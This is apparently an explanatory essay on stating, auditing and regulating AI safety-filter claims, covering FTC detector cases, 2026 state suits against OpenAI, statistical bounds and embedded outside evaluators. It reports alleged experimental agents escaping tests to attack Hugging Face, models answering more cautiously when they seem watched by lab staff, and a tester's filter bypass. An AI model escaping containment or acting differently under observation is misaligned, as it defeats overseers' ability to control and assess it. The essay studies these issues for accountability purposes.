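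These state laws have no comprehensive federal counterpart. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that an AI regulation bill was still before Congress in November, despite support from OpenAI and Anthropic. Executive Order 14409 covers advanced AI, but executive orders direct federal agencies and don't create a general duty for companies. A policy project announced in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* aims to strengthen the order with independent assessment and published criteria for the government's "trusted partners". For now, the federal rule that most directly governs what a developer says about a filter is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which long predates AI and bans unfair or deceptive business practices.

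### Two detectors and the Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can treat a performance claim as deceptive if it is false or if the company lacked adequate evidence when it made it. The FTC has applied this rule to learned detectors, which, like safety filters, can miss what they are meant to catch and raise false alarms.

Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as over 98% accurate on all types of text. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), the company had trained or tuned the underlying model only for academic writing, while its customers submitted marketing text. On non-academic AI-written text, the model was right about 53% of the time. The alleged fault was that the claim covered text outside the model's operating domain. Even a sound test on student essays wouldn't have supported a claim about marketing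 copy.

The FTC was not entirely consistent about what its 53% figure measures. Its formal notice applies the figure to AI-written text, which would make it a detection rate. An FTC press release calls it the accuracy on general-purpose content. CyberScoop quotes an FTC official saying the product "did no better than a coin toss". That comparison is fair if 53% is the overall accuracy on an even mix of human and AI text. If it is a detection rate, the comparison also depends on how often the product wrongly flags human writing, which a coin toss would do half the time.

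Workado settled, and may now make claims about such products only if the claims aren't misleading and it has "competent and reliable evidence" for them at the time. The proposed order specified that the evidence must be sufficient in quantity, quality and timeliness, and that Workado must post a description of it within a day of making a claim. The FTC approved the final order 3–0. The phrase "competent and reliable" doesn't correspond to a particular ε or β. The law firm Crowell & Moring advises in its client alert *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) that the standard for AI performance claims is still developing and will probably require information about how a model was trained and tested.

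The FTC alleged that Evolv, whose AI-based weapons scanners were in more than 800 American schools, advertised that the scanners would detect all weapons. Read literally, this is a deterministic claim, which a single missed weapon would refute. In October 2022, a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. School officials raised the sensitivity, after which the complaint gives a "50% false alarm rate". This could mean that half of the alarms were false or that half of all checks produced a false alarm.

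Evolv had also promised fewer false alarms and lower staffing costs than metal detectors. Ferguson (2024) explains in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* that the scanners allegedly missed guns and knives at average settings, and that at settings that caught more of them, false alarms removed much of the advantage over metal detectors. A developer of a language-model filter would make the same mistake by quoting the miss rate at a strict threshold beside the refusal rate at a lenient one.

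The second count against Evolv concerned a test report that the company called "fully independent". The FTC alleged that Evolv had helped design the experiment and worked with the testers to remove negative information from the report. The proposed settlement also covers misstatements about testing and its results. Evolv denied wrongdoing, according to Government Technology's *FTC Slams Weapons-Detection Tech Firm Evolv for Marketing*. Both cases show what the FTC considers deceptive, but they ended in settlements, so no court found that either company broke the law.

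The FTC also opened inquiries into AI developers in 2026. It uses an inquiry to collect evidence and may close it without accusing anyone, so developers can't yet learn from these inquiries what evidence a safety claim needs.

### The 2026 state suits against OpenAI

State attorneys general have gone further and sued, alleging both deception and inadequate safeguards. The two accusations need different evidence. A state proves deception by comparing what the company told people with what was true or what the company knew. Whether the safeguards were inadequate depends on how the protection compares with what the law requires, whatever the company said about it.

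Florida's June 2026 suit against OpenAI includes claims for deceptive trade practices and fraudulent misrepresentation, and separate claims for negligence, strict liability and public nuisance (PPC Land, 2026). Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, while strict liability can make a seller responsible for a defective product even if it took care. Publishing an accurate miss rate would help OpenAI against the deception and misrepresentation claims, but it might hurt the company against the others by showing that it knew about the remaining risk.

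On 14 October, eight more states sued separately in their own courts. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states accuse OpenAI of violating consumer protection laws by misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety and failing to disclose known risks. They also allege that the chatbot can reinforce delusions, give dangerous medical advice and encourage self-harm. OpenAI answered that it has built "industry-leading" protections for young users and that "no system can be perfect", according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The second remark would be a good reply to someone who had expected a deterministic guarantee, but the states' deception claim depends on what OpenAI led customers to expect.

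California's suit, filed on 16 November under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, concerns safeguards during testing. In July, agents running on experimental OpenAI models reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public with assurances that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. It separately alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by testing models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment.

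According to the complaint, OpenAI puts safeguards on the models it releases but deliberately omits or removes them while training and experimenting. If that is right, the claim "our models have cyber safeguards" could be true of the released models but not of those running on the research computers from which the attack came. California also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Without a denominator, that count can't be turned into a failure rate, but it would be strong evidence against a claim that the test environment always contained the agents.

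Barmann reports that OpenAI said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified. This may bear on what counts as reasonable care, but it isn't a defense against the charge that OpenAI's own assurances were misleading. None of the accusations in these suits has been proven, and a court could accept one kind and reject the other.

### Prescribing a level of proof

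If legislators set a required level of proof, developers would know the standard before release instead of learning it from a lawsuit. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November by the British House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, makes much of the case for public standards. Britain has no legislative framework for the safety of the most advanced models. The committee identifies ten gaps, including the lack of defined acceptable risks, independent checks on safety claims, and safety evidence before release. It argues that a government accountable to Parliament must decide which risks society should accept. AISI can advise, but it isn't a regulator, and voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that a company will act when its own assessment is more favourable than AISI's.

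The case for starting with disclosure is that nobody yet knows which standard would work. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study, argues that rules made too early may entrench ineffective policies, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. Singer and colleagues see California's SB 53 as a way to gather evidence in the meantime. Under the law, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies get powers to check. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. Singer and colleagues consider SB 53 insufficient and want California to strengthen independent evaluation and incident reporting.

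A company can comply with a disclosure requirement by choosing a low standard and describing it accurately. Martino Lena's proposal is meant to reduce this problem without prescribing a standard. The AI Office would keep a public list of the points in a model's life where developers have to make value judgements, and each developer would record its choices against that list. Officials could then compare companies and challenge the outliers.

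Martino Lena's examples include OpenAI's decision to count refusals as successes when it measured GPT-6 Astra's capabilities. Suppose a model completes 30 of 100 dangerous tasks, fails at 30 and refuses 40. Its measured capability is 70% if refusals count as successes and 30% if they count as failures. The higher figure is more cautious, because a jailbreak might remove the refusals. But a reader who compares it with another company's 30% could conclude that the models differ in capability when the companies only counted refusals differently.

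A prescribed number would have the same problem unless the regulator also specified how to count. If a law required filters to block 99% of attacks, a developer could comply by testing on old attacks that every filter already stops. The regulator would need to define a failure, choose who or what judges whether one occurred, and keep a supply of new attacks that developers hadn't seen. Most of this work is unnecessary for the suggested limit on self-driving vehicles because people agree on what a road death is and can count the hours driven. For language-model filters, regulators could more realistically begin by requiring every developer to report results on a common test, along with the number of attempts and the conditions. They could set a pass mark once they have results to compare.

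Some of the October suits would have courts impose a level of proof sooner. According to Xinhua, they seek to restrict the development of self-improving models unless developers can demonstrate that the models are aligned with human values. No agreed test for such alignment exists, so the order would in practice be a ban unless the court also specified what would count as a demonstration.

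## Writing the claim and auditing it

Few companies publish a safety claim that an outsider could prove false. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are discussing how to audit AI companies before the companies have made any structured, standardised claims to audit. Cotra is writing about the risk of losing control of AI, which nobody has a settled way to measure. A filter's miss rate is easier to measure, so a developer can make a claim about it that outsiders can check.

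Suppose a company that runs a chatbot advertises, "Our filter blocks 99.9% of harmful requests." To get this figure, staff drew a random sample of 300,000 from the 100 million English requests that the company's consumer app received in October 2026. Reviewers labelled 3,000 of these harmful and 297,000 harmless. Engineers ran the filter on all 300,000, and it blocked 2,997 of the harmful requests (99.9%) and 1,188 of the harmless ones.

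### Filling in the claim

Before choosing any wording, the company should write down eight things:

- Failure: the filter passes a harmful request. "Harmful" means that reviewers labelled it so under instructions the company publishes.
- Unit: one request, rather than one user or one conversation.
- Cases: English-language requests to the consumer app in October 2026.
- System: version 4.2 of the filter, with a threshold of 0.7, in front of version 9 of the chatbot.
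- Kind and numbers: PAC-style, with ε = 0.26% and β = 5%.
- Assumptions: the entries in an assumption register, such as the one below.
- Not tested: other languages, images, uploaded files, the programming interface, and people who keep rewording a blocked request until it works.
- Expiry: the events after which the company will stop making the claim.

The 0.26% is the binomial bound for three misses in 3,000 cases at 95% confidence. The same counts support "at least 99.9%" with only about 35% confidence, because a filter that missed exactly 1 in 1,000 would show three misses or fewer about 65% of the time. To claim 99.9% with 95% confidence from a sample of this size, the company would have needed zero misses.

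The bound holds for October even if a few users sent most of the harmful requests, because staff picked requests at random from a month that was already over. Extending it to November requires assuming that the traffic stays similar. The company should put October's result and its expectation for later months in separate sentences.

### Four versions of the sentence

The company cannot make a deterministic version of the advertised claim, because nobody can define the set of harmful requests exactly and the test has already found three misses. It can prove a narrower claim: "Our app sends no request to the chatbot unless the filter has scored it below 0.7." This claim relies on a short program that refuses the request if the filter crashes or takes too long. It does not guarantee that the score is right.

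A probabilistic guarantee would need a justified distribution for how people word harmful requests. If engineers fitted a bell curve to the filter's scores, they would have no reason to trust the curve's tail, where all the misses are.

The company can make a sound probabilistic claim about a part of the system where it supplies the randomness. Suppose its software picks 2% of the passed requests at random for human review. The company can then say, "If someone gets 100 harmful requests past the filter, there is an 87% chance that a reviewer will read at least one." That probability is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, and calculating it doesn't require a guess about users.

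The PAC-style version is available:

"In October 2026, version 4.2 of our filter let through at most 26 of every 10,000 requests that our reviewers would label harmful, among English-language requests to our consumer app. We calculated this limit from a random sample, using a method that gives a correct limit for at least 95% of samples."

So is an empirical version, which can include results that no bound applies to:

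"In a random sample of October's requests, our filter blocked 2,997 of the 3,000 that reviewers labelled harmful and 1,188 of the 297,000 they labelled harmless. In a separate test, 12 paid testers attacked the filter for 400 hours in total. One found a method that got most harmful requests through."

The company should publish the PAC-style version and the testers' result together. The first bounds the miss rate in ordinary traffic, and the second shows that readers shouldn't expect the same rate against a determined attacker. The advertisement's arithmetic was correct, but it didn't mention attackers.

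### How people read percentages, "likely" and "guaranteed"

Readers can misunderstand a correct claim, and psychologists have measured how often this happens. Suppose a reader learns that 1% of requests are harmful, and that the filter blocks 99.9% of those and 0.4% of the rest. A common mistake is to conclude that a blocked request has a 99.9% chance of being harmful. The correct probability is easier to see from counts. The filter blocked 4,185 requests, and 2,997 of them, or about 72%, were harmful.

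Psychologists call such counts natural frequencies. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer (1998) gave 48 doctors similar problems about medical tests. The doctors solved 10% of them when the information came as probabilities and 46% when it came as natural frequencies. McDowell and Jacobs (2017) pooled many such experiments and found a smaller gain, from 4% to 24%. Most people still got the answer wrong, so a developer should publish the counts and also do the calculation for the reader.

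Counts should also have the same denominator. In an experiment by Yamagishi (1997), people rated a disease that kills 1,286 out of 10,000 people as riskier than one that kills 24.14 out of 100, although the second is nearly twice as deadly. A company that writes "26 in 10,000" for misses should write "40 in 10,000" for false alarms, not "1 in 250".

Words convey probability less reliably than numbers. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses a calibrated scale on which "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1%. Budescu and colleagues (2014) tested the scale on members of the public in 24 countries and found that readers took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numerical range beside each term brought their interpretations closer to the official meaning.

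Knapp, Raynor and Berry (2004) found much larger misreadings among 120 heart patients in Britain. Under European guidance, a "rare" side effect affects at most 1 patient in 1,000. Patients who read that a side effect was "rare" estimated its probability at 18% on average, while those who saw a percentage instead estimated 2.1%.

The IPCC's scale is also too coarse for filters, because "exceptionally unlikely" would cover both a filter that misses 1 attack in 100 and one that misses 1 in a million. The panel uses a second scale, from "very low" to "very high" confidence, to rate the quality of evidence and how far experts agree. That scale suits assumptions with no failure rate, such as whether next month's traffic will resemble this month's. But a developer who uses it has to distinguish this confidence rating from the confidence level of a PAC-style claim.

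Even people with statistical training misread confidence levels. Hoekstra and colleagues (2014) showed 120 researchers six false interpretations of a 95% confidence interval, and the researchers accepted more than three of them on average. This is why the company's PAC-style statement describes what the method does instead of using the word "confidence".

There is little direct evidence on how people understand "guaranteed" or "certified" in a claim about AI, but research on similar words suggests that people read too much into them. In a survey of 2,944 American adults by Schwartz and Woloshin (2011), 39% wrongly believed that the US drug regulator approves only extremely effective drugs, and 25% wrongly believed that it approves only drugs without serious side effects. A product's name can mislead too. In a survey of about 2,000 drivers by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 48%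 thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using a system called "Autopilot", compared with a third or fewer for systems with other names.

A developer can avoid most of this by stating the condition in the same sentence as the word "guarantee", and by using "certified" only when naming the certifier and the property certified. Companies that fear losing trust by admitting uncertainty can give a numerical range. In five experiments with 5,780 people, van der Bles and colleagues (2020) found that a range lowered trust only slightly, whereas a vague verbal statement that the number was uncertain lowered it more.

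### An assumption register

The register records what the company is relying on and what would happen to the claim if each assumption were false.

| Assumption | Evidence | If it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accuracy: reviewers recognise harmful requests. | Two reviewers labelled each request and a third settled disagreements. No specialist has re-read the requests labelled harmless. | The filter may miss many harmful requests that the reviewers also missed. |
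| Distributional stability: later harmful requests resemble October's. | The mix of topics and request lengths changed little from August to October. | If 1% of harmful requests use a new method that always works, up to about 126 in 10,000 get through instead of 26. |
| Random selection: every October request had the same chance of entering the sample. | The company kept the program that drew the sample. | No bound applies, and the company can report only its counts. |
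| Untouched data: nobody used the sample to train or adjust the filter. | The training team had no access to the files. | The bound is void until the company draws a new sample. |
| Coverage: every request passes through the filter. | The logs contain a filter score for each request. | Requests that skip the filter could all get through. |

For a robot whose filter relies on a learned model of its motion, the first row would instead list the error bound r, the runs engineers used to estimate it, and the controller used in those runs.

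The evidence column should show where evidence is missing. Here the company has no specialist check on its "harmless" labels, so its claim covers only harm that its reviewers recognise. Each row also needs a named person who must act if the assumption fails. Otherwise, staff who notice a problem may assume someone else is dealing with it.

### When the claim expires

A true claim about October will stay true, but the company's right to use the result to describe its current product expires. The company should name in advance the events that end this right, because once it has printed the claim in advertisements, its staff will have a reason to call any particular change minor.

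The claim covers only the setup the company tested. It no longer applies once the company updates the filter, changes the threshold, switches to a new chatbot model (even with the same filter), or adds a new route to the model, such as file uploads.

A drift alarm needs a numerical rule. Suppose reviewers read a random 10,000 requests a week, of which about 100 are harmful, and the claim expires if the filter missed three or more of the harmful ones. If the true miss rate stays at 0.26%, this rule produces a false alarm about once in eight years. If the rate jumps to 5%, the rule catches it in the first week 88% of the time. But a rise to 1% would typically go unnoticed for about three months. If that is too slow, the reviewers have to read more requests each week, or the company can use the betting monitor described earlier, which adds up evidence from week to week.

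A known bypass needs a definition too, such as any method that gets at least half of a fixed list of 20 harmful requests past the filter. The paid tester in the example has already found one. This doesn't contradict the October figure, because hardly anyone was using the method then. If somebody posts it online, the claim should expire the same day, without waiting for the weekly sample.

The company should also set a date, such as 90 days after the test, in case none of the other triggers works.

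### Seven checks for an auditor

An auditor can check the claim in the order below, starting with whether the company tested the product it sells.

| Check | Access needed | Finding that downgrades the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the version tested | The archived filter and its settings, and ordinary customer accounts | The live filter treats the same requests differently, so the claim describes an old product. |
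| Redraw or re-label a sample | October's raw requests and the labelling instructions | Specialists find harmful requests that the reviewers missed, so the stated miss rate is too low. |
| Check that calibration data were untouched | Training data, file-access records and the filter's change history | The training data contain near-copies of sample requests, so only an empirical claim remains. |
| Recompute the bound | The counts, which the company can publish | The formula gives a weaker bound, which replaces the published one. |
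| Test under a chosen shift | Unlimited queries to the filter, with no account bans | One kind of request often gets through, so the claim has to exclude it or limit its share of traffic. |
| Read the stopping rule | The dated test plan and a list of every test run | Staff stopped because the results looked good, so only an empirical claim remains. |
| Examine incidents | The incident log, bug-bounty reports and private conversations with staff | The company knew of a working bypass, so it has to disclose the bypass or withdraw the claim. |

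For the first check, the auditor can compare digital fingerprints, short codes calculated from a file that change if anything in the file changes. The auditor can also run the same thousand requests through the archived filter and the live product to find differences in how the company has connected the parts. The requests to the live product should come from ordinary accounts. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, describes an experiment by the nonprofit lab Transluce in which models tended to answer more cautiously when they appeared to be talking to employees of AI companies. The effect was small on average, but an auditor can easily avoid it by using ordinary accounts.

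Re-labelling is the check most likely to change the result. Suppose specialists re-read 3,000 of the 295,812 requests that the reviewers labelled harmless and the filter passed, and they find two that are harmful. At that rate, the sample would contain about 197 further misses. The filter would then have missed about 200 of roughly 3,200 harmful requests, so it would block about 94% instead of 99.9%. With only two cases to go on, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 19%, but the auditor would know that most of this uncertainty comes from the company's reviewers rather than its filter.

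Recomputing a number sometimes shows that the public wording is firmer than the evidence. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example about the speed of AI research rather than a filter. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the report, it called it plausible that the speed-up exceeded two. METR, a nonprofit that assesses risks from advanced models, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

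An auditor should choose a shift within the cases the claim covers. Suppose the auditor rewrites 300 of the harmful requests as scenes from a novel, still in English, and the filter misses 30 of them. If such requests make up 2% of harmful traffic, they add about 20 misses per 10,000, which could fit within the limit of 26. At 10%, they add 100 and exceed the limit. The company should then add this kind of request to its register and track its share of harmful traffic every week.

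Reviewers can stop early without doing harm if they planned to read until they had found a set number of harmful requests, such as 3,000, because that rule doesn't depend on how many the filter missed. The list of test runs matters more, because it shows how many versions the company tried.

Incident records provide a rough check on the bound. About 1% of October's 100 million requests, or one million, were harmful, so the bound allows about 2,600 misses. If the support team has confirmed 4,000 misses, either the sample was unlucky or one of the assumptions is false. A count below 2,600 would not confirm the bound, because users who ask for harmful responses and get them rarely report it.

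An auditor can downgrade a claim without finding the system dangerous. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that catastrophic risk from its model Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion, citing evidence that had appeared since the model's release, but found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support it. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR considered too small and too coarse, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". Likewise, an auditor of the chatbot company might believe that the filter works well but still remove the 99.9% figure from its claim.

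The public report alone would have been a poor basis for that review. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the private material that METR also used: five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In late 2026, both companies began letting outside evaluators work on their premises. The arrangements cover much more than filters, but they determine which of the seven checks an outsider can run and publish.

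Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, and Anthropic encourages staff to share information with them. Anthropic can't veto publication and can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified. These terms appear in a Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*.

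Narrow categories can still cover a lot of evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could state its main conclusions freely, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A House of Commons committee asked Anthropic for the redacted evidence. White (2026), who heads the company's operations in the UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of 4 December because the information could accelerate other AI developers. He accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

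OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire as assessors. METR's part comes closest to a filter audit. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed during the company's largest reinforcement-learning run, and that the two have provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of the monitors themselves.

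Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of a six-week pilot in unusual detail. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the participating staff. Those staff can read the models' raw reasoning, many past transcripts and OpenAI's safety-case documents. OpenAI decides on requests for further access, and Transluce will report which requests OpenAI declined. OpenAI can ask for redactions of non-public information, and Transluce is allowed to say whether these affected its conclusions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version of the report.

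Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI. Under terms that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can ask for evidence to be redacted, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

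That rule could weaken the last two checks, because staff are often the best source on abandoned tests and unreported incidents. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes the researcher Sydney Von Arx, who objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. If an employee contacts Apollo without prior approval, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

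Close access to a company can also bias its auditors. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, told Krywko that giving auditors desks beside the company's staff was a recipe for "cultural capture", in which auditors come to share the company's outlook. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, shares that worry but says auditors need access to people more than to documents. A reasonable compromise would be to rotate the evaluators and have colleagues who don't work on site review their conclusions.

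*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. This delay is sensible when a bypass still works, since publishing it would help attackers. But customers would meanwhile keep reading a claim that the company and the auditor know is out of date. To avoid this, the company could suspend the claim at once and explain why later.

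### What can stay secret

Developers have good reasons to hide parts of a filter. An attacker with a copy could test millions of disguises in private, without risking an account ban. A list of successful attacks is useful to attackers until the developer has fixed each one. A published test set soon stops being a fair test because developers, deliberately or not, train on it. Sharing the material with auditors also creates another place to steal it from. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and probed its systems in May, although it believes they reached no sensitive information.

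The traditional answer in cryptography to arguments for secrecy is Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 principle that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. For filters, the principle suggests that a developer should assume attackers will learn the general design, as Anthropic did in its first classifier bounty when it told participants how the filter was built. The principle doesn't justify publishing the filter itself, because a filter has no key that the developer can change after a leak.

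Most of what makes a claim checkable can be public. The company in the example can publish its definition of harm, the sampling method, all four counts, the number of versions it tested, the hours its testers spent and the fact that one tester found a bypass. It can also publish digital fingerprints of the filter, the test set and the test plan on the day it finishes each one. These reveal practically nothing about the contents, but an auditor who later sees the files can use them to confirm that nobody has altered the files. The company can share the filter, the test requests and the working bypass with the auditor alone.

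Commercial secrecy is a weaker reason for withholding a filter's results than for withholding the research data in METR's report. Knowing that a filter missed three requests in 3,000 doesn't help a rival build a better chatbot. If a company redacts such a count, readers have to trust the auditor about the claim, and the published version should state this.
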